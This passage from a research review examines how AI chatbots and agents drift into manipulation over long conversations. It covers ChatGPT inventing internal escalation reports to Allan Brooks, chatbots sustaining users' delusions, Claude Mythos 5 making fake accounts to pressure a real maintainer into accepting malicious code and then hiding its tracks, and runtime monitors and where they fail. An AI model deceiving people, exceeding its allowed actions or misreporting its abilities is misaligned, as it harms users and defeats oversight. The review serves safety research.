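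Early changes in belief would make this curve harder to interpret. Average manipulation could fall as people agree, even while the model becomes more manipulative toward the few who still resist. Plotting manipulation cues separately for people who changed their minds early and people who never did would reveal this.

### What ethics rules leave untested

Researchers cannot expose participants to the conversations that would reveal most about dangerous drift. In these experiments, a model may urge someone to choose an invented sleeping tablet, but not to stop taking a real medicine. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so they used small bonuses and invented products. Shen and colleagues excluded self-harm, illegal acts and severe coercion, and acknowledge that they may therefore have underestimated manipulation when the stakes are higher.

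The rules also limit conversation length, which is central to the study of drift. Frantzi and colleagues list time limits among their measures to reduce harm, and PersuasionTrace stopped conversations after ten minutes. Participants must also be free to quit, so those who feel pressured may drop out, leaving the milder conversations in the data.

In most of the studies, researchers conceal something, such as the model's goal, and then explain it in a debriefing. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. The debriefing should undo any false belief, so researchers cannot ethically leave one in place to see how long it lasts. All five studies measured their effects immediately after the conversation, and none shows what happens when a person returns to the same persuader every day for a month.

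### Why simulated targets draw out more manipulation

Simulated targets avoid these limits because nobody gets hurt, but they change the results. Akbulut and colleagues repeated their public policy conversations with language models in place of the human participants. The share of replies with a manipulative cue rose from 30.3% with people to 64.5% with simulated participants when the model was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it had only a covert goal. When the model was asked only to help the simulated participant decide, the figure was 1.9%, so the judge was not flagging replies indiscriminately.

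Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increase to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. Their simulated participants had assigned personalities, and some had instructions to resist or challenge the model's suggestions. A target who keeps objecting gives a persuader more chances to try something new. Real participants may have agreed early, or kept talking without objecting much. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it by comparing cue rates for resistant and compliant personalities.

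The persuader's instructions may also have differed. According to the paper, the researchers could prompt the model to act more adversarially than was acceptable with human participants, because no real people were involved. If they did so in these conversations, some of the extra manipulation came from the prompt rather than the target. As with the false claims in Smith and colleagues' study, examining the model's first replies would help separate the two causes.

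Simulated targets also differ from people in what persuades them. Moore and colleagues replaced the persuader with a program that repeated one sentence, stating that the claim was true or that it was false. Ordinary language models playing the target moved more after this sentence than after GPT-5's arguments. Simulated targets could also move much further in one direction than the other. One that was also given a description of related beliefs moved by 92 points when the persuader argued that people convicted of serious crimes should regain the vote. It did not move at all when the persuader argued the opposite from a matching starting point.

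A simulated user could distort how the persuader behaves within a single conversation. If the simulated user wavers at the first appeal to guilt, as CogManip's often do when the model targets a weakness, the transcript then contains an example of guilt working, and the persuader may continue in the same way. If a person found the appeal irritating, the transcript would not contain that example.

Moore and colleagues built an alternative simulated target that tracks its beliefs explicitly. For each claim under debate, it stores probabilities for several related beliefs, such as whether short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each of the persuader's messages into separate points, a formula updates the probabilities, and the model then writes a reply that fits them. This target changed its view less in response to the repeated sentence than to GPT-5's arguments. An LLM judge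 gave its conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and about 64 for those with ordinary simulated targets.

However, when the researchers started each simulator from a real participant's beliefs and compared the outcomes, the new target's average error was 0.143 and the ordinary model's was 0.145. The new target is less affected by empty repetition, but it is hardly better at predicting what a particular person will come to believe. The study also does not test whether the new target draws out the same tactics from a persuader as a person would. Researchers could test this by giving the same persuader, with identical instructions, both human and simulated targets and comparing the cues in its replies turn by turn.

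## Case reports of long conversations and real incidents

Ethics rules keep experiments with people short and their stakes low. Some chatbot users have had conversations that went on for weeks and ended badly, and have shared the transcripts. These transcripts show how a model's claims develop over thousands of messages with a real person. They can't show how a persuader treats an assigned goal, because nobody had told these chatbots to persuade the user of anything. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, by contrast, a model did have a goal, and it pressured a stranger in order to achieve it.

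### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

In May 2025, ChatGPT drew Allan Brooks into delusions that lasted nearly a month. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcript of more than a million words with Brooks's permission. ChatGPT told Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, that the fate of the world was in his hands, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency. Accepting one such claim can make the next easier to accept. For example, someone who believes he has found a serious security flaw has a good reason to warn the authorities.

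The clearest example of a claim growing came at the end, when Brooks wanted to report what had happened. ChatGPT first said it would "escalate this conversation internally". When Brooks asked whether that was true, it said that his distress had automatically triggered a flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later, he asked about the status of the report, and ChatGPT said that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a high-severity incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such abilities.

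Each answer is more detailed than the one before, although nothing had happened in between to justify the added detail. This could be a commitment effect, but ChatGPT might have made the same claims in a fresh conversation, and Brooks's questions invited more detail each time. Adler describes another distressed user who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives, which suggests that the model tended more generally to overstate its abilities. Replaying Brooks's later questions after an honest first answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

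When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

Adler also reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages when applied to the transcript afterwards. Software could therefore recognise many of the troubling replies from their text. But showing drift would require flag rates for successive parts of the conversation.

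### Logs from 19 users

Brooks's case is one of many. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations left users highly confident in outlandish beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19 users' chat logs, which contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

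Some of these users answered a survey for people who had been psychologically harmed by chatbots. Others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. This is a sensible way to collect severe cases, but the study can't estimate how often long conversations go wrong. It also has no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much without harm, so behaviour that is common in these logs may be equally common in harmless ones.

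The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming that the chatbot was sentient. Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 on the relevant codes, with the three preceding messages as context. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for some, including those about self-harm and violence.

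To check Gemini's labels, the researchers coded 560 items by hand, with three raters per item. Gemini agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time. Among the 280 items drawn at random, Gemini found a match in 49 and the human majority in only 25, so the reported frequencies are probably too high overall. Gemini was least reliable on the code for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, which would cover ChatGPT's false promises to Brooks. Its agreement with the human raters there was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.08).

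With that caution, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. More than 70% of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy (more than 80% according to the paper's introduction). The sycophancy codes include summarising what the user has just said, which ordinary helpful replies also often do.

In one log, a user discussing AI sentience with a chatbot cited articles and the views of acquaintances as evidence against the idea. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others wanted to suppress. No operator had asked for this, but the chatbot was in effect using fear to defend a position.

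### Conversation length in the logs

Moore and colleagues also tested whether certain messages predict longer conversations by estimating how many more messages would follow each one, given its position in the conversation. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

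The researchers suggest that such messages may encourage people to keep talking, or may appear because people keep talking, and that safeguards may weaken over many turns. The analysis can't separate these possibilities. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, while one halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50. Once the calculation accounts for relative position, it mostly compares long conversations with short ones. It shows that romantic messages are concentrated in long conversations, but not that they become more common as a conversation goes on. People who form a romantic attachment to a chatbot may simply talk to it longer.

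A second analysis found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. This suggests that chatbots often followed the user's lead, although an earlier message from the chatbot may have prompted the user.

News coverage drew a stronger conclusion than the paper, which describes its results as correlations. Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that chatbots appeared to stoke delusional beliefs over long interactions. Moore said in the article that chatbots "encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

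### How users and chatbots influence each other

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used essentially the same logs to study which side keeps a delusion going. An LLM judge marked whether each message endorsed a delusion, which 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of chatbots' messages did. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every such message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. After *k* further messages from the side under influence, the remaining effect is

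*β* × e^(−*λk*),

where *β* is the initial strength and *λ* the rate of decay. The effect is in log-odds, so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of another delusional message by about 2.7. The table applies the formula to the study's estimates. The last column is the average effect of all earlier messages combined, which depends on how often delusional messages occurred.

| Influence of a delusional message | Initial strength | After 1 message | After 3 messages | Average combined effect |
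|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message has a very strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect almost disappears within three replies. A chatbot's own delusional message has a weaker initial effect that lasts much longer, so the effects of successive messages add up. On average, this accumulated effect roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to set off sharp increases in delusion, while chatbots keep it going.

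The model also fitted the data significantly worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user. The chatbot's messages therefore helped predict what the user would write next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predicted. This is evidence that chatbots do more than echo their users, but it does not prove that they caused the delusions.

A topic that continues over many messages could produce much the same pattern as self-influence. If a user and a chatbot discuss a theory of conscious machines at length, many replies in a row will endorse it, even if no reply affects the next. The labelling may add to the apparent effect, because the judge read three earlier messages before labelling each one, and these may have influenced the label. The statistical model also has no term for conversation length, so it can't show whether the same message has more effect in the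 thousandth exchange than in the tenth.

The chatbot's own earlier replies still plausibly contributed to the drift. Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced one concerning reply in simulated mental health conversations and found that later replies improved. Researchers could run a similar test on real logs without exposing anyone to harm. They would replace a delusional reply in a copy of the transcript, then have the chatbot answer the user's next message again.

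Public discussion has mostly blamed sycophancy for these cases. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* presents a formal model in which a chatbot that favours agreement can lead even a perfectly rational user into false confidence. The model shows that this mechanism is possible, but it does not establish what happened in any particular case. Sycophancy could also combine with self-influence if a chatbot adopts a user's idea to be agreeable, then keeps defending it because its own endorsement is now in the transcript.

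### Developers' safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This is some evidence of the problem, because the company can see far more long conversations than outside researchers can. But it doesn't show whether the longer history itself makes the safeguards less reliable or longer conversations contain more chances to fail.

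Moore and colleagues report that the changes OpenAI described in August 2025 included more empathic replies, referrals to services such as crisis lines, and human review when a user indicates a risk of physical harm. Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. Most of these measures depend on signs of a crisis or on the user's age, so they could miss an adult like Brooks, who may become steadily more deluded without mentioning self-harm.

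GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats in the logs and GPT-5 for 11.8%. The GPT-5 messages still contained sycophancy and delusions, but there was too little data to tell whether GPT-5 did better or worse.

The researchers confirmed by hand 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These figures pool messages from all stages of a conversation, so they don't show whether responses got worse as conversations got longer. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has produced a harmful message. A test that only presents a delusional user to a chatbot with a clean history would not measure this.

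### Pressure on a software maintainer

The July 2026 case involved an agent with a clear goal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to retrieve protected data from a small simulated network. AISI allowed internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse, both of which were normal for its tests but not for public use.

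Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, describes how the worst run began. After its permitted attempts failed, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then submitted malicious code to a GitHub project that it believed the machine used. The project belonged to people with no connection to the test.

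According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The pressure therefore came after earlier steps had failed, and the attempt at concealment after a further setback. Moving from permitted methods to deceiving a real person fits the definition of tactical escalation. Nobody had told the model to deceive or persuade anyone. It used persuasion to complete a technical task.

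In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, which may have pushed it towards other methods. But failure may not be the whole cause, because AISI reports that in some runs the model went beyond the rules even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI also had not explicitly forbidden social engineering (manipulating people to get past security).

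Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs. The Mythos 5 rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do this in an independent run, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. These later agents were partly continuing an earlier agent's conduct, like the trading agents that took over a drifting portfolio.

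In October, AISI researchers published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the incident in simulated settings. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. A model's stated view of a tactic is therefore weak evidence that it will avoid the tactic while pursuing a goal.

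Constantin, citing Anthropic's assessment, reports that newer Claude models began the attack far less often in replays. But AISI (2026) found that the newer models' outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. The replays also don't show how much the failed attempts contributed, which could be measured by starting the model at the same point with and without those attempts in its history.

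A cautious maintainer prevented the worst outcome. Nothing was checking the agent's actions against the test's rules as it worked, so AISI's first alert came from general security software that detected unusual network traffic. AISI has since begun adding monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a run.

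## Monitors that read the transcript as it grows

A runtime monitor scores a conversation in progress and can raise an alarm before it ends. A monitor that reads only the transcript works with any model, including one whose internal activity the operator cannot inspect. So far, most designers have built such monitors to catch hostile users rather than manipulative models.

### From scores to an alarm

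After each new message, a monitor scores the message together with the messages before it, uses the score to update a running state, and acts if that state has reached a threshold. The running state can be a single number or a long list of numbers inside a neural network.

The simplest design has no running state and raises an alarm when any one reply scores above a limit. It misses a persuader that applies moderate pressure in every reply. A cumulative-sum rule catches this by adding up small excesses. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this family of methods for monitoring language models and traces it to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. A version for manipulation scores from 0 to 10 is

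*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + score − 2),

with *S* starting at 0 and an alarm when it reaches 4. The number 2 is the level of pressure that the monitor tolerates. The table applies the rule to the steadily escalating conversation from the earlier comparison of trajectory measures.

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

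The cumulative rule raises the alarm at the fifth reply, one reply earlier than a single-reply limit of 6 would. But this comparison favours the cumulative rule, which raises an alarm whenever the limit does, because a reply that scores 6 adds 4 to the sum by itself. It also raises alarms in other cases, such as after four replies in a row that score 3, so it will produce more false alarms.

A fair comparison sets both rules to the same false alarm rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) did this for false statements within a single generated text. In the cases it caught, a learned cumulative rule raised the alarm 11 to 13 tokens after the false statement began, while a rule without accumulation took 31. The cumulative rule's delay was still far above the theoretical minimum, which was about 1.3 tokens at a 1% false alarm rate.

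The tolerated level has to be higher than the average score of ordinary conversations. If harmless replies averaged 2.5, the sum would grow by about 0.5 per reply and trigger an alarm in a typical conversation by the eighth reply. This could easily happen with a judge that gives higher scores as the transcript gets longer. However, a persuader whose replies always score 2, or alternate between 3 and 1, would never trigger the alarm.

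*SafeDream* (2026), a monitor for attacks spread over several turns, sets the tolerated level to the average risk score in harmless conversations. When the cumulative sum approaches the threshold, the monitor runs a more thorough check. The paper notes that the cumulative-sum rule provably has the shortest delay for a given false alarm rate. But the classic proof assumes independent scores and one abrupt change, while replies in a conversation depend on each other and drift is often gradual.

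The rule also estimates when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes the standard method of going back to the last time the sum was 0. In the example, this was after the third reply, so the escalation probably began with the fourth. An operator could use this estimate to decide where to cut the manipulative part from a transcript.

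### Conversational Risk Accumulation

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, use the term Conversational Risk Accumulation for conversations that become dangerous although no single message looks dangerous. A typical case is a hostile user who splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. Their framework computes three signals after every exchange:

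- Drift is the distance between the conversation's opening purpose and a summary of its current state. A program converts both into vectors and subtracts the cosine of the angle between them from 1.
- Information accumulation tracks what the model has revealed about each person or organisation. Sensitive facts carry more weight, and the formula squares the share of possible facts revealed, so two facts out of six count as 0.11 and five out of six as 0.69.
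- The compliance gradient is the trend in refusals over the last six replies. It rises as the model refuses less often.

The framework rescales drift (*D*) and the compliance gradient (*C*) so that they lie between 0 and 1, as information accumulation (*I*) already does. The risk score is then

*R* = 0.35*D* + 0.45*I* + 0.20*C*,

and the default warning comes at 0.45. The researchers also trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, to replace this weighted sum. It carries a state forward from turn to turn and reads the three signals along with five other features, such as the length of the reply. A variant, CRA-Net DA, has additional training that discourages it from recognising particular types of attack.

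The main test used 1,200 artificial conversations with eight user messages each. Half contained an attack, and half were harmless conversations on the same topics. In a second version, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the templates behind the conversations. The table shows each detector's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation (0.5 is chance). The false alarm rates are for thresholds intended to catch 90% of attacks.

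| Detector | AUROC, original | False alarms, original | AUROC, paraphrased | False alarms, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 66.7% | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 29.2% | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 | 0% |

The weighted sum barely beats chance. CRA-Net did worse after paraphrasing, which suggests that it had partly memorised the templates' wording. An ordinary LLM judge with the whole transcript made no mistakes, so these artificial attacks were not hard to recognise. Mishra and colleagues consider such a judge too slow and expensive to run on every conversation.

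The paper measures detection speed by "turns-to-detection", the number of turns left in the conversation when the alarm comes, so a higher number is better. In the original test, CRA-Net scored 1.83 and CRA-Net DA scored 3.65, which puts their alarms at about the sixth and fourth user messages, respectively. The conversations are labeled to show where each attack begins, but the paper does not report how long after that point the alarms come.

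False alarms depend heavily on the threshold. The researchers ran CRA-Net DA on 1,000 ordinary conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. In a larger test with five types of attack, a threshold of 0.476 flagged all 1,000 chats, while a threshold of 0.492 flagged none and still caught every attack in the test set. Nearly all the ordinary chats must therefore score within 0.016 of each other, just below the higher threshold, and a slight change in how people write could push them over it. The researchers chose that threshold using the same 1,000 chats, so the false alarm rate of zero is probably too optimistic.

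The detector did much worse on types of attack that were missing from its training data. When the researchers left out one of the five types at a time, the average AUROC on the missing type was 0.647. The AUROC was only 0.259 for forbidden requests split into fragments, so these attacks usually scored lower than the harmless conversations. On 750 human-written attacks, the standard CRA-Net ranked conversations well (AUROC 0.919), but it caught only 21% of the attacks at the threshold taken from the artificial data.

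The three signals are poorly suited to detecting manipulation by the model, which would be another unfamiliar type. In the water filter conversation, the appeal to parental guilt stays on the subject of water, reveals no private information and follows no refusals. A version for persuasive models would need other signals, such as the number of manipulative cues or of claims unsupported by the operator's product information.

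### Tracking intent over a conversation

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also describes a monitor for catching hostile users. It converts each user message into a list of numbers, which a recurrent neural network uses to update a hidden state. The researchers, who work at the company Highflame, tested it on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. It caught 83% of the attacks, and 86% of its alarms were correct, which implies that it flagged about 3.5% of the harmless conversations.

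*DeepContext* needed 4.24 turns on average to detect an attack, and the median attack lasted seven turns. Another classifier, Qwen3Guard, averaged 3.12 turns but caught just 36% of the attacks. These averages exclude missed attacks, so a monitor that catches only obvious attacks can appear fast.

All four language models that Albrethsen and colleagues tested as judges did at least as well with only the last five turns as with the full conversation. Llama Guard 4, for example, had an F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.51 with the last five turns and 0.42 with the full conversation. The judges may lose track of weak signals in a long transcript, although GPT-4o-mini's perfect score in the previous study shows that this depends on the test. *DeepContext* would need changes before it could detect a manipulative model, because its encoder processes the user's messages but not the model's replies.

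*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* introduced the Intent Drift Score in 2025. The score is closer to the original meaning of goal drift, because it measures whether a model in a long task, such as tutoring or financial planning, is straying from what the user wants even though each step looks correct. It combines signals about the meaning, structure and timing of the dialogue. In tests on dialogue and planning tasks, its correlation with human ratings was above 0.82, and it identified drift earlier than BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of word overlap. This correlation does not show how many turns late an alarm would come or how many alarms would be false. BLEU and ROUGE are also weak baselines, since they were designed to grade translations and summaries.

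The score is prefix-monotone, meaning that another message can never lower it. It therefore can't reflect a persuader's recovery, and under a fixed threshold, long conversations will raise more alarms simply because they are long. A cumulative sum, by contrast, falls back to 0 after a few honest replies.

Anyone using such a score for persuasion also has to decide whose intent it should track. To detect an appeal to guilt that serves the shop's goal, the score would have to track the customer's intent or the limits in the shop's instructions.

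### The geometry of conversations

*PsychoPass*, a working paper by Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), studies the shape of the conversation and ignores what the messages say. It converts each message into a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where similar messages lie close together, and treats the conversation as a path through these points. The measured features include the path's total length, how direct it is, and whether it returns to earlier regions.

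Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 attacks in which one model gradually led another towards a forbidden request. A classifier using the path features predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.991, but conversation length accounted for nearly all of this performance. Successful attacks stopped after an average of 3.3 exchanges, while failed ones always continued to the limit of eight. When they compared only the first six exchanges of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With two exchanges, it was 0.61, still above chance.

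Mishra and colleagues found the same problem in CoSafe, a public dataset where every gradual attack has three user messages and every other conversation has one, so counting messages separates the two groups perfectly. When they compared the attacks with ordinary chats of equal length, their weighted sum had an AUROC of only 0.083, because the ordinary chats changed topic more than the attacks did. A monitor for persuaders could easily make both mistakes. Customers may leave when the pressure starts, which would make short conversations look dangerous, and friendly digressions may look like drift.

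After the correction for length, only a weak early signal about hostile users remains. Ozmen and Majumdar compared successful attacks with failed ones and included no ordinary conversations, so their results give no false alarm rate for everyday use. It is an open question whether a conversation changes shape when a persuader turns to manipulation.

### Private warnings in LLM Wardens

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on catching a manipulative model. A warden is a second language model that reads the conversation between a person and an AI system. After each message from the AI, it either sends the person a private note or stays silent. It cannot block messages or see the other model's private reasoning.

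The warden is an ordinary model prompted to step in only for clear signs of trouble, such as false urgency, guilt, suspicious claims, or pressure that grows after the person resists. Each note gives a risk level and two or three sentences of explanation with one concrete suggestion. The warden should stay silent if the person is handling the situation well or if it has nothing new to add.

In a preregistered trial, 120 people each made four decisions with the help of an AI system. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the decisions and gave honest help in the other two. Gemini 3 Flash played the AI with the hidden goal. A random half of the design included a warden, played by the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each chat lasted 9 to 11 turns.

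When the AI had a hidden goal, people chose the option that served it in 65.4% of conversations without a warden and 30.4% of those with one. The table shows the effect for each decision.

| Decision | Hidden goal of the AI | Reduction in its success |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Sell a worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points |
| File access | Get access to the person's entire home folder | 39 points |
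| Board pitch | Promote a bold strategy with a worse expected result | 38 points |
| Hiring | Promote the weaker candidate | 19 points (not significant) |

The warden's notes also lowered the share of good decisions in conversations with honest assistants, by 8.6 points on average. In the hiring task, the warden often flagged a normal discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it flagged sound advice about expected returns as possible manipulation, which encouraged people who already worried about the worst case. The harm was smaller than it looks in the file access task, because people who turned down a justified request usually offered something narrower, such as uploading a single file. In the board pitch, however, the warden led more people to the better choice.

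The trial is good evidence that warnings protect people, because it measured their decisions and assigned the wardens at random. It does not show which part of the intervention worked, since just knowing that a security adviser was watching may have made participants more suspicious. Some people would have chosen the worse option without any persuasion, so 65.4% overstates how often the AI changed a decision.

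The researchers also gave some of the hidden-goal models the participant's personality scores and answers to questions about programming, chatbots and investing. This didn't significantly affect the models' success, although the trial may have been too small to detect an effect.

The 16,212 simulated conversations covered 14 decisions and seven model families. Without a warden, the strongest model in each family achieved its hidden goal against the weakest one in 34.7% of conversations. A warden reduced this to 12.3%, but also lowered the success of honest assistants by 14.8 points. The next table shows how the result depended on the warden's ability.

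| Warden | Success of the hidden-goal model |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (same model as the target) | 13.5% |
| Medium | 12.8% |
| Strong (same model as the persuader) | 10.8% |

Even a warden no more capable than the target provided most of the protection. This may be because it is easier to spot pressure from the outside than to resist it during a conversation. In another comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the very small Gemma 3 4B struck the best balance between stopping manipulation and leaving honest advice alone. Telling the target to be sceptical also helped, but several wardens did better.

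The hidden-goal models' success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could only report a risk. The simulations may overstate the benefit for people, because the simulated targets followed the warden's advice very closely.

The models in *LLM Wardens* had a hidden goal from the beginning, so the study tests whether wardens detect manipulation rather than drift. The warden is told to watch for growing pressure, however, which makes it suited to detecting tactical escalation. In one hiring conversation, for example, it warned that the AI was spreading fear and adding pressure without supplying the evidence the person kept asking for. The paper reports how often wardens sent notes but not how soon the first useful one arrived. That delay could be measured by comparing the time of each note with manipulation scores for the replies.

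### False alarms when drift is rare

Tests of monitors usually contain a far higher share of harmful conversations than real use does. Half of the conversations in the warden trial involved a hidden goal, and 21% of those in the *DeepContext* test were attacks. In a deployed product, perhaps one conversation in 1,000 drifts seriously. If a monitor catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others, then out of 100,000 conversations it flags 90 of the 100 that drift and 999 of the 99,900 that are harmless. Only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

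| Conversations that drift | Correct alarms per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

For half of the alarms to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. By the same arithmetic, if *DeepContext* kept its detection and false alarm rates but only one conversation in 1,000 was an attack, the share of correct alarms would drop from 86% to about 2%. The share would be even lower for CompanionGuard, a classifier for AI companions that wrongly flagged 27% of safe examples.

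The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per conversation or per reply. If its errors are independent, a monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each reply will flag 18% of harmless 20-reply conversations. At the same rate of drift, only about one alarm in 200 would then be correct.

A second check can increase the share of alarms that are correct. If a stronger model reviews the 1,089 alarms and confirms 90% of the correct ones but only 5% of the false ones, 81 correct alarms and about 50 false ones remain, so 62% are correct. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because two language models tend to misjudge the same conversations.

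### Responses to an alarm

The number of false alarms an operator can accept depends on what each alarm triggers. A private note takes a few seconds of the customer's time, but a reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 1,089 alarms would need about 91 hours to find the 90 real cases.

**Warning the user** is the only one of these responses with strong evidence from studies with people. It leaves the decision to the user and still works if the model keeps manipulating them. But someone has to want the warning sent. A company that profits from making users feel guilty has little reason to install a monitor that warns them, so users might have to get one from somebody else.

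**Restating the limits** means reminding the model of its instructions, such as to recommend the filter honestly and not to invent deadlines. Reminders modestly reduced the divergence of simulated customers in *Drift No More?*, and restating a safety rule with a new request almost eliminated violations in the experiments on long-running agents. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, tested reminders in longer conversations, in which simulated users with unsupported beliefs talked to a chatbot for 12 turns. The chatbot received periodic grounding (repeated prompts to check claims against reality), a single safety instruction at the start, or neither.

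Nine simulated users talked to the chatbot under each of the three conditions, for a total of only 27 conversations. Two language models scored how far the chatbot endorsed the unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because only 4 of the 512 possible ways of swapping the two conditions within the nine pairs would give a difference at least this large.

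However, periodic grounding did no better than the single instruction (a difference of 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.18). The pilot therefore supports giving the model a clear limit, but it does not support repeating that limit. The judges did not see the reminders, but a program correctly guessed the condition from the chatbot's text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Differences in style may therefore have influenced the scores.

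*AI-induced psychosis*, a student poster by the same four researchers, Chung, Liu and colleagues, reports better results from repetition. In tests with GPT-4o, the average rating for confirming delusions was 1.95 without intervention, 1.38 with therapist-style instructions and 1.04 with periodic grounding. Combining the two with summaries of the user's beliefs gave 1.19, slightly worse than grounding alone. The benefit of grounding also grew over the conversation, as one would expect if reminders counteract drift.

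These results are less certain than they appear. The main statistical test treated about 408 ratings as independent, although they apparently came from 36 conversations. The poster also describes a scale from 1 to 5, but a mean of 1.04 with a standard deviation of 1.13 is impossible on that scale. The scale probably started lower, so the main result, a 47% reduction, depends on an arbitrary zero point.

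Both studies used reminders on a fixed schedule, and in both the chatbot endorsed a user's beliefs rather than pursuing a goal of its own, so neither shows whether a reminder would stop a persuader that had already begun to manipulate.

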